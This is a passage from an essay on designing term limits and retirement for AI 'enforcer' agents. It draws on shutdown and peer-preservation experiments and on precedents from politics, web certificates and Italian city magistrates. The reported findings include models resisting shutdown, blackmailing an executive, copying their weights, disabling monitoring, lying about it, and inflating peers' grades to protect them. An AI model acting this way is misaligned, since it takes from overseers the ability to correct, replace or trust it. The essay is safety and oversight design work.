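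When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3. In Grok 4 it fell only to 72 per cent, but dropped to 2 per cent when the message put shutdown ahead of every other instruction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports about 90 per cent for Grok 4 even under strengthened instructions. Palisade tested instructions in both the system prompt and the user's message, so Chin's figure may come from a different version of the test.

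In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested a simpler explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not tell which came first. Using a similar set-up, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to its shutdown in 84 per cent of runs when told in advance to comply. With a clearer message that put shutdown first and explained what to do, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the message added that the machine would wipe it and a newer model would replace it. The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

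In another version, the request to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. This result is less reassuring for enforcers because guarding section 4, unlike solving a set of maths problems, never ends, so shutdown will always interrupt an enforcer's task. The operator should make leaving on schedule part of the task from the first day, and state plainly that retirement takes priority over any open case.

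A reader of the post objected in a comment that these results fit instrumental convergence well. The reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is reasoning exactly as the theory predicts, and that an explicit instruction may only outweigh that reasoning for now. The reply was that protecting a particular task differs from having learned to preserve oneself in general, and that the experiment offers no evidence of the latter. The narrower motive may be enough to cause the operator trouble, since an enforcer could have it every day of its service.

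Thorstad has other objections to drawing broad conclusions from Palisade's study. It tested a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. The results for the other 12 could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. These objections are fair if the study is used as evidence about a global catastrophe. But the operator in section 4 needs to worry about the model it has installed, and the large differences between models are a reason to test each one.

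### Blackmail and other harmful responses

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, as Chin describes it, researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

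The researchers had removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals, and they said they had not seen such blackmail in real use. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, applies the argument about ambiguous instructions to these tests too. Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it suspected a test. A model that behaves well in an obvious test may therefore behave worse at its retirement.

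Chin also describes tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models. After o1 received a strong goal and found messages about its coming replacement, it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs. In a related test, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of runs. When the researchers questioned it about its misbehaviour, it denied it or gave a false account in 99 per cent of cases. Apollo was testing whether o1 could behave this way, not how often it would do so in ordinary work. Still, its answers suggest that asking a retiring enforcer whether it has tampered with anything is a poor check.

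Google DeepMind published research in March 2026 that attributes blackmail and similar behaviour mainly to prompts. According to Kahn's Fortune report, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being*... (2026), this behaviour dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of achieving the goal. Prompts in real business systems almost never do this. *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, may be the same research, because its findings closely match this description.

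Hopman and colleagues tested agents in four realistic settings and found almost no scheming under ordinary prompts. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified data in 3 per cent of runs of a budgeting task after identifying its own deletion as the cheapest option. Adding language from earlier safety tests that encouraged independence and determination raised the rate to 91 per cent. Most passages from commercial products had little effect, but one from a web browser's AI agent raised the rate to 59 per cent. With that passage included, removing one tool cut the rate to 7 per cent, but removing all the tools produced a rate of 63 per cent.

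The low starting rates are encouraging for operators, but the swings make them hard to rely on. If the operator tests the enforcer on section 4 and then adds a tool, or a sentence about persistence to its prompt, the earlier result may no longer hold. Enforcers are also likely to have prompts that stress determination, since one that gives up easily is of little use against a rogue agent.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour for the quality of their evidence. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating does not estimate how likely the behaviour is. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and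 it notes that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour under fully realistic conditions.

Chin reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate in its own test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero. But Anthropic found other misconduct in high-risk tests in 2026, including secret tampering with code and misleading changes to transcripts that would bias later decisions. An enforcer that altered its records like this could mislead the staff who review it and the successor that inherits its cases.

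Sabotage of a successor is less well studied. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists "successor system manipulation" among seven categories of risk, for which the researchers generated more than 1,000 test scenarios. Across all seven, 11 open models showed risky behaviour in 14 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer generations of models did much better, though the researchers suspect that these models may also be better at recognising tests.

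### Protection by other AI systems

Even if an incumbent doesn't resist retirement, another AI system might resist on its behalf. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied this behaviour in eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked for a fictional company, either grading another AI agent or managing the files that held that agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down. The model was not instructed to prevent the shutdown and learned only about its past dealings with the other agent.

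All eight models protected the other agent in some runs. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they expected people to be watching. The models protected agents with a record of cooperation more strongly, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

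Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31 per cent of trials when it knew of another agent, compared with 1 per cent when it did not. An operator who tests each of the 12 enforcers alone could therefore miss resistance that appears when they work as a fleet.

Critics suspect that the experiment's design produced the result, and that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a commentary on the study, quotes the researcher Yujin Potter's reply that her team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. The explanation that prompts stressed a goal fits this study less well. Dawn Song, who led it, told Kahn that the prompts contained no such language. Her team also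 saw Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copy weights when it ran in software that companies use to build agents.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that protection occurs and generally grows with a good working relationship, but could not confirm how common protection is. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model or the service behind it.

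The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs. The models may instead be reluctant to harm any colleague. That reluctance would normally be a good quality, but here it would still leave the operator with inflated grades for an enforcer that should be retired.

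Training might only change the form that protection takes. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the total rate of misbehaviour stayed near 16 per cent across three stages of training, but copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent while pretending to comply under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. This is only one model, but the change is unwelcome because an operator can detect a copied file more easily than pretended compliance.

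On section 4, these findings are a reason to keep the other 11 enforcers out of the retirement. They have worked beside the incumbent for months, share its incident log, and may know it as a reliable partner. Staff could instead have a separate model grade the incumbent, without telling that model about the enforcers' past cooperation or the consequences of a low grade. Ordinary software, with no model involved, can cancel the incumbent's keys and stop its machine.

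### Training an enforcer not to mind

Another approach is to build an enforcer with no reason to resist. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has worked on when an AI has a reason to interfere with its own shutdown. In a simple numerical case, let U be the value the AI places on continuing and P the value it places on shutdown. If it does nothing, shutdown happens with probability g. If it interferes, the probability falls to f. Interference then gains it:

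(g − f)(U − P)

Suppose the enforcer in section 4 values continued service (U) at 10 and retirement (P) at 4. If interfering would lower the chance of retirement from 95 to 55 per cent, its expected gain is 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4. As long as U is larger than P, the enforcer gains something by interfering, and it will do so whenever that gain is larger than what it loses in the process. If P is larger than U, it has a reason to bring about its own shutdown. Only an enforcer that is indifferent between the two outcomes has no reason to influence whether it is retired.

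Thornley proposes AI systems that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an enforcer would prefer eight months of good work to eight months of bad work, but would have no preference between eight months of service and twelve.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with simple agents that move around a grid and collect coins. Some squares hold a button that makes the game last longer. The training reward encouraged agents to vary how long the game lasted and to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The measure of indifference was:

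Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here L is the length of the game, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, the maximum. One that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that indifference can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and ten in the long one. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game and collects ten, while a neutral agent collects 5.5 on average. The loss grows with the value of the extra time. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this loss. It should matter less for an enforcer with a fixed term, because the operator wants the enforcer to give up the extra time.

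A more serious difficulty is that a rogue agent may also want to shut an enforcer down, and an enforcer wholly indifferent to its end date would have no reason of its own to defend itself. Indifference also does not guarantee that the enforcer leaves. The neutral agents in the grid still chose the longer game half the time, so an enforcer that could extend its term without giving anything up might sometimes do so. Both problems suggest that systems outside the enforcer should control the date and protect against intruders. Agents in a grid are also very different from a language model that reads logs, so the results may not carry over.

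Thorstad prefers agents that respond to the reasons for a request. If a person asks an AI to stop, the request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an AI that cares about consequences should take this into account. This works well for an emergency stop but less well for a term limit, because a scheduled retirement comes whether or not anything is wrong. The incumbent in section 4 could correctly conclude that the date is not evidence about its own conduct. It would need to respect the rule itself, or understand why the operator cannot make exceptions for enforcers that seem sound.

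Operators could also rehearse retirements during training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed mathematically that if training leaves an agent's preferences in new situations entirely open, the agent may be very likely to avoid shutdown in those situations. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because modern models apply lessons from familiar situations to new ones, but he accepts that more training experience with shutdown requests could help. The real retirement should be less novel to an enforcer that has practised handing over dozens of times.

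Trained attitudes can fade, however. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a larger model that earlier researchers had trained to accept impermanence. That training had reduced self-interested misbehaviour in tests, but later training on harmless, unrelated data could erase the effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. Mixing some of the model's own ordinary answers into the training from the start made the attitude more durable. An enforcer that continues to train in service might lose its acceptance of retirement too, so the operator should test for that acceptance again near the end of the term.

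In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such a system by making shutdown the reward for it. If the system gained dangerous abilities, it would probably use them to shut itself down, which would warn its developers. It might also misbehave to provoke people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is manageable.

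The idea is better suited to a laboratory than to section 4. A rogue agent could get the section left unguarded just by offering the enforcer what the enforcer already wanted. Even without an attacker, an enforcer that hoped to leave might do so during an incident.

### Removal that needs no cooperation

The operator can avoid relying on the enforcer's attitude by making retirement work without its help. The hardware timer in Castro and Liskov's system already works this way, and Chin recommends shutdown mechanisms that do not depend on the agent agreeing that shutdown is appropriate.

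On section 4, the incumbent's keys expire with its term number unless staff renew them. The incumbent has no permission to change the clock, the list of valid keys or the program that stops its machine, and its weights are on storage it cannot write to. The operator should rehearse the whole procedure on a copy of the section that treats its term as over, because a mechanism nobody has used for a year may fail for reasons unrelated to resistance.

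Such a design deals well with open sabotage of the shutdown. It does less about harm the incumbent did earlier, such as writing misleading notes or making a copy of itself that nobody knows about. It also doesn't prevent the incumbent from giving biased advice to persuade people not to use the mechanism. If staff can postpone a retirement, the incumbent can get around the hardware timer by persuading them, and over eight months it may have learned which arguments they find convincing. The operator could reduce this risk by accepting only facts about open cases from the incumbent, and no comments on its own retirement.

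These restrictions also reduce speed and flexibility. An enforcer with no control over its own machine cannot repair it during an attack, and keys that expire automatically could leave section 4 unguarded if the successor is late. The operator's tested reserve candidate should fill in then, so that nobody has to ask the incumbent to stay.

### A mild retirement

The operator could also try to reduce the enforcer's incentive to interfere, which in the formula above depends on the difference between continuing and retirement. Training for indifference tries to change how the enforcer values that difference, while a milder retirement raises P directly.

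Research on political leaders supports the general idea. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when they have less to fear from losing office. Democratic leaders usually fare well after leaving office, whereas dictators more often face exile, prison or death. A dictator may therefore take great risks, including war, to stay in power.

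Daniel Krcmaric found a related effect in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018). Leaders responsible for atrocities were once about as likely as other leaders to flee into exile. They became less likely to flee after Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet was arrested in London in 1998, apparently because exile no longer protected them from prosecution. The prospect of punishment may deter some atrocities, but it also gives guilty leaders a reason to stay in power.

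Anthropic has made retirement milder for its own models. In November 2025 it committed to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not commit to acting on them. Kahn adds that Anthropic now states in its written principles for Claude that it will look for ways to keep the weights even if the company closes.

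A little experimental evidence suggests that mild terms could help. In the study by Hopman and colleagues, the passage from the browser agent raised Gemini 3 Pro's scheming to 59 per cent when the model faced deletion of its weights. The rate fell to 3 per cent when it faced only replacement. According to Chin, models in Palisade's tests resisted more when told that they would never run again. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that even models facing a wipe complied fully, as long as the instructions were clear. Mild terms may therefore matter most where instructions or training have failed.

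The comparison with leaders is imperfect because nobody knows whether a model has anything comparable to a dictator's fear of prison. A leader can also see how his predecessors fared, while an AI enforcer has to take the operator's word. Researchers routinely tell models about shutdowns that are not real, so a model has some reason to doubt what it hears about its retirement. Kahn also suggests that Anthropic's promise could teach Claude that preventing deletion is important, which might encourage it to protect other models.

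If an enforcer's goal is to keep guarding section 4, preserving it does not meet that goal, because an archived model cannot do the job. Promising to bring it back would defeat the term limit. The operator should encrypt the archive, because an intruder who stole the weights could study them for weaknesses or run the enforcer elsewhere.

Inspecting enforcers after retirement creates a version of Krcmaric's dilemma for the operator. An enforcer that expects inspection may behave better during its term because of it, but if a bad result led to deletion, an enforcer that had misbehaved would have the strongest reason to resist retirement. The operator could promise to preserve every retired enforcer whatever the results, and use them to correct the enforcer's decisions and train later models. This would cost little more than storage, and a guilty enforcer would have less to gain from staying.

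## Keeping the limit in force

Expiring keys and an automatic shutdown can remove an enforcer that resists replacement, but the people in charge can still decide not to use them. On the last day of its term, the enforcer on section 4 may have a clean record, satisfied customers and a successor that is not quite ready. Staff who would never tolerate sabotage by the enforcer might willingly extend its term by three months.

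### What happens if nobody acts

The operator should name the person who ends each term under section 4 and give that person the power to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that oversight does not arise by accident, so organisations have to assign it to particular people. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The named person may still forget, go on holiday or give in to pressure, so the rule also has to cover what happens if they do nothing.

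An enforcer's authority can continue until someone revokes it, or it can lapse unless someone renews it. If staff miss one due date in ten and there are 12 changeovers a year, they miss about one a year. When authority continues by default, a missed date leaves the enforcer serving past its term, and nobody may notice because everything on its section still works. When authority lapses by default, the section loses its enforcer at midnight and the operator hears about it within minutes. The lapse is more dangerous that night, but staff are far more likely to fix it than an overrun.

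Web security already uses scheduled expiry on a large scale. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file that carries an issuer's digital signature and an expiry date. The issuer can also revoke a certificate early, for instance after someone steals the site's secret key. In April 2025 the issuers and browser makers who agree on the rules decided to rely more on expiry. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, as Hicks notes in *47-Day TLS Certificates*, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

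The reason for limiting certificate lifetimes that is most relevant here is that revocation is unreliable. The issuer has to learn of a problem and act on it, and the browser then has to check with an outside service that may be slow, overloaded or out of date. According to the ballot, revocation does not consistently happen on time even when everyone knows which certificates must be revoked. Expiry only requires the browser to check a date. A lifetime limit also helps when a domain changes hands, because the old owner's certificate may still work.

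To revoke an enforcer's authority, someone has to notice the problem and decide to act, and the message has to reach every machine the enforcer can command. A machine that loses its connection during an attack would keep accepting the old enforcer's commands. If the enforcer's key has an expiry date, the machine needs only a reliable clock to stop accepting them on time. Short-lived keys also limit the harm from bad record-keeping. If staff issued a 12-month key in the incumbent's last week and didn't record it, the key would work for almost another year, while a 47-day key would expire within seven weeks.

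*Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that issuers refused to accept shorter certificate lifetimes in 2020, and Apple imposed the 398-day limit anyway. Issuers had little choice, since a certificate that Apple's devices reject is of little use. In the scheme from section 4, the machines that receive the enforcer's orders can apply its term limit in the same way, by rejecting any order with an expired key.

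Lapse by default causes an outage whenever renewal fails. Akamai, which sells web security services, says the move from yearly to 47-day certificates multiplies the work by nine and that sites which track renewals by hand are certain to have outages. Akamai has a commercial reason to stress this, but the ninefold figure is plausible. A year contains 7.8 periods of 47 days, and a site that renewed a week early each time would renew about nine times a year.

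Repeated outages could also lead people to abandon the safeguard. TWCA of Taiwan, one of the abstaining issuers, feared that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, a blog post from another vendor. An operator tired of lapses might likewise issue a permanent emergency key, which would be worse than a longer limit.

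The industry's usual remedy is to renew certificates automatically. This suits websites because a certificate's lifetime is not a term limit, and the same owner can keep renewing for decades. If an enforcer's authority renewed automatically with no end date, it would no longer lapse unless somebody revoked it.

The operator therefore needs two dates, an expiry date for each key and a final date for renewals. Keys could last 30 days and renew automatically until the final date, after which the software stops renewing them. If no successor is in place by then, the software should assign the section to the tested reserve candidate, so that the enforcer still changes and the section stays guarded even if nobody makes the decision on time.

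### An overseer that can shorten a term but not extend it

The operator might want an AI to watch over these dates too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a useful restriction on such an overseer. In its design, every AI agent has a legally responsible person, and software checks each act against written terms before it happens. A learning component studies how that person decides doubtful cases. It may narrow an agent's authority, require another approval or refer a case to a person, but it cannot widen authority beyond the written terms. Only the responsible people can do that, through a formal amendment. If the component makes a mistake or colludes with the agent, it may fail to restrict something, but it cannot permit what the terms forbid.

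Applied to time, this rule would let an overseeing AI end the term on section 4 early but never extend it. That guards against the usual temptation, which is to keep an enforcer that seems to work. But a rogue agent would benefit if a strict enforcer were removed early, and might feed the overseer false evidence. Blycha and colleagues also limit narrowing, because a wrongful restriction could leave the agent's owner in breach of contract. The operator could let the overseer suspend only one enforcer at a time, and only after the reserve has taken over. The overseer should not be one of the other 11 enforcers, since models in experiments have protected their peers from shutdown.

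A gap in the design could weaken term limits. If the responsible person keeps approving the same kind of act, the component can propose a permanent change to the terms, which needs only one approval. After three short extensions on section 4, it might propose making them standard, and busy staff might agree. The operator should prevent such proposals from changing the final date. The whole architecture is also untested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

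### How presidents outstay their terms

The people who wrote a limit, or their successors, can also change it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied what happened when presidents in 106 countries reached their term limits. They found 234 occasions between 2000 and August 2018 when a term was due to expire, and report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay. They counted 60 attempts to get around a limit. None involved simply ignoring the constitution, and 40 succeeded.

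| Main method | Attempts | Successes | A similar move on section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | The operator lengthens the term of the serving enforcer |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by a court | 6 | 5 | Staff decide that months on standby do not count |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | The successor defers to the retired enforcer's advice |
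| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | "Model A.1" begins a fresh term |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | The successor is never quite ready |

There are few cases of any method except amendment, and a president who can replace a whole constitution is probably strong enough to succeed by other means. We can learn more from the failures. Amending a constitution happens in public and gives opponents time to organise, and most of the failed amendments met widespread popular resistance. Courts were much less help. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped an attempt, while courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts.

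Delay is probably the most likely of the methods in section 4, because nobody has to decide to break the rule. President José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola should have left office in 2002, the year his country's civil war formally ended. The election did not take place until 2012, and each time it was postponed on the grounds that the country needed more time to prepare. If the reserve candidate had a fixed date to take over, the operator could not use that excuse.

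Guatemala dealt more firmly with an attempt at evasion. Its constitution bars a president's close relatives from running for the office, so in 2011 President Álvaro Colom's wife announced that she would divorce him and run. The country's supreme court kept her off the ballot because the divorce was plainly meant to evade the rule. Whoever checks the lineage of the next enforcer needs the same freedom to look past a new name and paperwork.

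The public is unlikely to protest if the term limit for the enforcer on section 4 is loosened, so the operator has to set up safeguards in advance. It could require public notice of any proposed change and the consent of the other organisations that share the network. It could also apply any longer term only to enforcers that have not yet entered service, so that the incumbent would have no stake in the change.

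*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a precommitment that restricts a country's ability to keep a popular leader. On that view, a limit that fails whenever the incumbent is popular has almost no effect, since unpopular incumbents tend to leave anyway.

A limit that lets the enforcer return after a break might meet less resistance than a permanent one. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a temporary exit, because they can hope to return, and that their absence gives rivals time to grow stronger. The operator of an AI enforcer has less to gain from a temporary exit, because expiring keys remove the enforcer whether or not it agrees, and its return could bring back an undetected security compromise.

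### The FBI director's ten-year term

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, until his death in 1972. In 1976 Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term. According to Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024), Congress worried that a president might interfere in investigations, as Richard Nixon's White House had done, or that a long-serving director might collect so many secrets and favours that nobody could hold him to account. The ten-year term is only a maximum, because the law leaves the president free to dismiss a director at any time.

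Robert Mueller became director of the FBI a week before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In May 2011, President Barack Obama asked Congress to let him stay for two more years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Report 112-23* (2011) gives as reasons the threat of revenge for the killing of Osama bin Laden, plans for an attack on the tenth anniversary of the 2001 attacks, and changes of leadership at the CIA and the Defense Department. James Comey, who later succeeded Mueller, told the committee that there is never a great time to change directors but that some times are dangerous.

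The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the longer one person manages such an agency, the harder it is for overseers to keep control. Mueller was the first director since Hoover to serve ten full years, the ACLU noted, so Congress set the limit aside the first time it would have forced anyone out.

The exception was at least narrow. The committee's bill would have extended Mueller's term directly, but Congress passed a stricter version that required a new nomination and a new vote. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2014) records that Obama signed the law on 26 July 2011 and the Senate confirmed Mueller the next day by 100 to 0, after agreeing to limit debate to two hours. He left in September 2013, when the extra two years ended. Neither of the next two directors reached ten years, so it is still unclear whether the "one-time exception" set a precedent.

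An operator could copy the form of this exception, with its named incumbent, fixed length and separate vote, but its timing is a weaker model. The process took 11 weeks, which would be far too long during an attack on a computer network. Part of the emergency was also foreseeable, because the dates of the tenth anniversary and the end of Mueller's term had been known for a decade. The government could have prepared a successor much earlier.

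### The return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to an AI model can lead its developer to reverse a retirement within days. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model like a friend. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite renewed protests from some users. It had given about two weeks' notice and said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

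GPT-4o policed nothing and no rule required OpenAI to retire it, so bringing it back broke no limit. The reversal may even have been the right decision, since the first removal gave people no time to adjust. But the protests reflected users' fondness for the model, and a model's eagerness to please may be part of what makes people fond of it. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. This is worrying for an enforcer, because customers on section 4 could be just as fond of one that lets things through. If its retirement causes an outcry, the operator should help customers whose software has stopped working and give longer notice next time, without giving the old enforcer its powers back.

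### A term that ends during an attack

Suppose the term on section 4 ends at midnight and a rogue agent has been spreading there since noon. The incumbent knows the case, while the successor has watched the section for a month but never commanded it. A clumsy handover could let the rogue agent escape, and that risk is the best argument for an exception that the operator is likely to hear.

The exception is also easy to abuse. If section 4 is under attack on five days in every 30, and the other sections are similar, about two of the fleet's 12 changeovers a year will fall on such a day by chance. A rogue agent that had already compromised the incumbent could attack on every due date. An incumbent could also extend its own term by deliberately being slow to end an attack.

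Most of these cases need no exception if the operator schedules handovers before the limit. It could plan each one for the end of month 11 and set the final date at the end of month 12. An attack during month 12 would then delay the handover without breaking the rule. The fleet would need about 13 handovers a year instead of 12.

For an attack in the last days of month 12, the operator could write a rule like this in advance:

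- Two named people who do not run section 4 from day to day may jointly grant one extension of 72 hours, using logs that the incumbent could not edit.
- During the extension, the incumbent commands only the machines already under attack, and the successor takes over the rest of the section.
- The incumbent's keys expire after 72 hours, and the software does not accept a second extension.
- If the successor fails, the reserve candidate takes its place.
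- The operator publishes the extension, and an outside reviewer examines it within a month.

The choice of three days is a judgement, and some attacks last for weeks. The successor would then have to take over during an attack, though it would already have worked on it alongside the incumbent for three days. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that terms written in advance can omit something that turns out to matter. For example, the successor and the reserve might share a flaw that the rogue agent has just found. People could still disconnect the section, though this would do great harm to its customers. If that were impossible, the least bad option would be the one Congress chose, which was to have a separate body make a new appointment for a stated period.

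### The podestà

Medieval Italian cities faced a similar problem in choosing someone to keep order between armed families. From the late twelfth century, many of them hired a *podestà*, an outsider who served a short fixed term as chief magistrate and often as military commander. The economic historian Avner Greif has studied Genoa, which adopted the system in the 1190s after years of fighting between its leading clans.

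The Genoese podestà came from another city, served for one year and brought his own judges and about 20 soldiers. He could not trade, buy property, marry into a local family or socialise with the inhabitants. At the end of the year he had to stay for about two weeks while auditors, who could fine him, examined his conduct. Daniel Waley's *The Italian City-Republics*, among other histories, describes similar rules across northern and central Italy, where many cities later shortened the term to six months.

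Greif explains this success more by the balance of force than by the podestà's honesty. The podestà had too few soldiers to seize the city but enough to decide a fight between two clans, so each clan expected to lose if it attacked first. He had little reason to help one clan win, because a clan that controlled Genoa would no longer need him and might not pay him.

Some of the podestà's arrangement carries over to section 4. A successor from a separately trained line is the closest equivalent to an outsider, and it could bring its own tools, as the podestà brought his judges. The operator could also forbid private channels between the enforcer and customers. The salary has no clear counterpart, since nobody knows what, if anything, an AI would want at the end of its term.

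The podestà system did not last. Some thirteenth-century cities kept one powerful lord in the post for years or even for life, and lords eventually took over many of the cities that had once hired outsiders. In Genoa, according to Greif, the podestà kept the peace without removing the clans' reasons to arm against each other, which weakened the system in the long run. A term limit on AI enforcers could fail in the same way if rogue agents grow stronger while the enforcement fleet does not.

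### An audit at the end of each term

The operator could have every departing enforcer audited, as the podestà was in his final two weeks. It would first transfer the enforcer's powers to the successor, then freeze a copy of the enforcer along with its notes and transcript, so that the enforcer could not alter the evidence. The auditors should be people who did not work with the incumbent. They should sample decisions from the whole term, since an enforcer that expects an audit may behave better than usual in its last few months.

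Auditors can compare an enforcer's decisions at the end of its term with those it made at the start. On the first day, the operator stores 400 test cases and the new enforcer's decisions on them. At the end, the auditors run the frozen copy of the incumbent on the same cases with the names changed. They also run the archived original, because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. If the original changes 8 of its 400 decisions and the incumbent changes 36, of which 30 are more lenient, something in its service has changed the incumbent. Some of the changes may be improvements, such as learning that a customer's month-end tests are harmless, so people have to read all 36. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which looks for drift across many decisions instead of correcting them one at a time.

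Auditors list the enforcer's access and resources by comparing the permissions the operator approved on the first day of its term with the network's records on the last. The list covers accounts, scheduled programs, storage, computing time and exemptions the enforcer has granted. Anything missing from the operator's register deserves the closest look. Before the handover, staff can also switch the enforcer off for an hour while the reserve stands in, and count what else stops working as a rough measure of how entrenched the enforcer is.

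**Auditors should test the successor on cases the incumbent has already decided.** If the two systems disagree on 40 cases out of 1,000, for example, reviewers judge those 40 without knowing which system made which decision. The auditors also count how many of the incumbent's known mistakes the successor repeats.

One audit provides little evidence about how long a term should be, but the fleet would produce about one a month. The operator could also run the 400 test cases every quarter to see when changes begin.

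| Pattern over several audits | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes or unlisted access appear well before the end | The term is too long | End it before the usual point of change |
| Nothing has changed by the end, and successors spend most of their terms catching up | The term is too short | Try a longer one on one or two sections |
| Successors repeat the incumbent's mistakes, or the old permissions return within weeks | Replacement is pointless in its present form | Choose a less similar successor, or clear more of what surrounds it |
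| The faults were there on the first day | The term limits the damage but cannot prevent it | Test harder before installation |

Suppose the share of harmful changes is 1 per cent after three months, 1 per cent after six and 7 per cent after nine. A six-month term would then avoid most of the harmful changes. But if a successor needs four months to become as accurate as the enforcer it replaced, section 4 would have a less accurate enforcer for two-thirds of every term. The operator would have to weigh the harmful changes avoided against the new enforcer's additional errors, or find a way to shorten the learning period.

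A clean audit may mean only that the auditors missed something. To find out how often they do, the operator could hide faults in ten copies of an enforcer and mix them with sound ones. On the earlier figure, an enforcer has a 39 per cent chance of being compromised by the end of a 12-month term. A clean audit lowers that chance to 28 per cent if the auditors find only four of the ten planted faults, and to 6 per cent if they find nine. Only a clean result from auditors who find nine would justify a longer term, and the new length should apply to the next enforcer on section 4, not to the one that has just passed.
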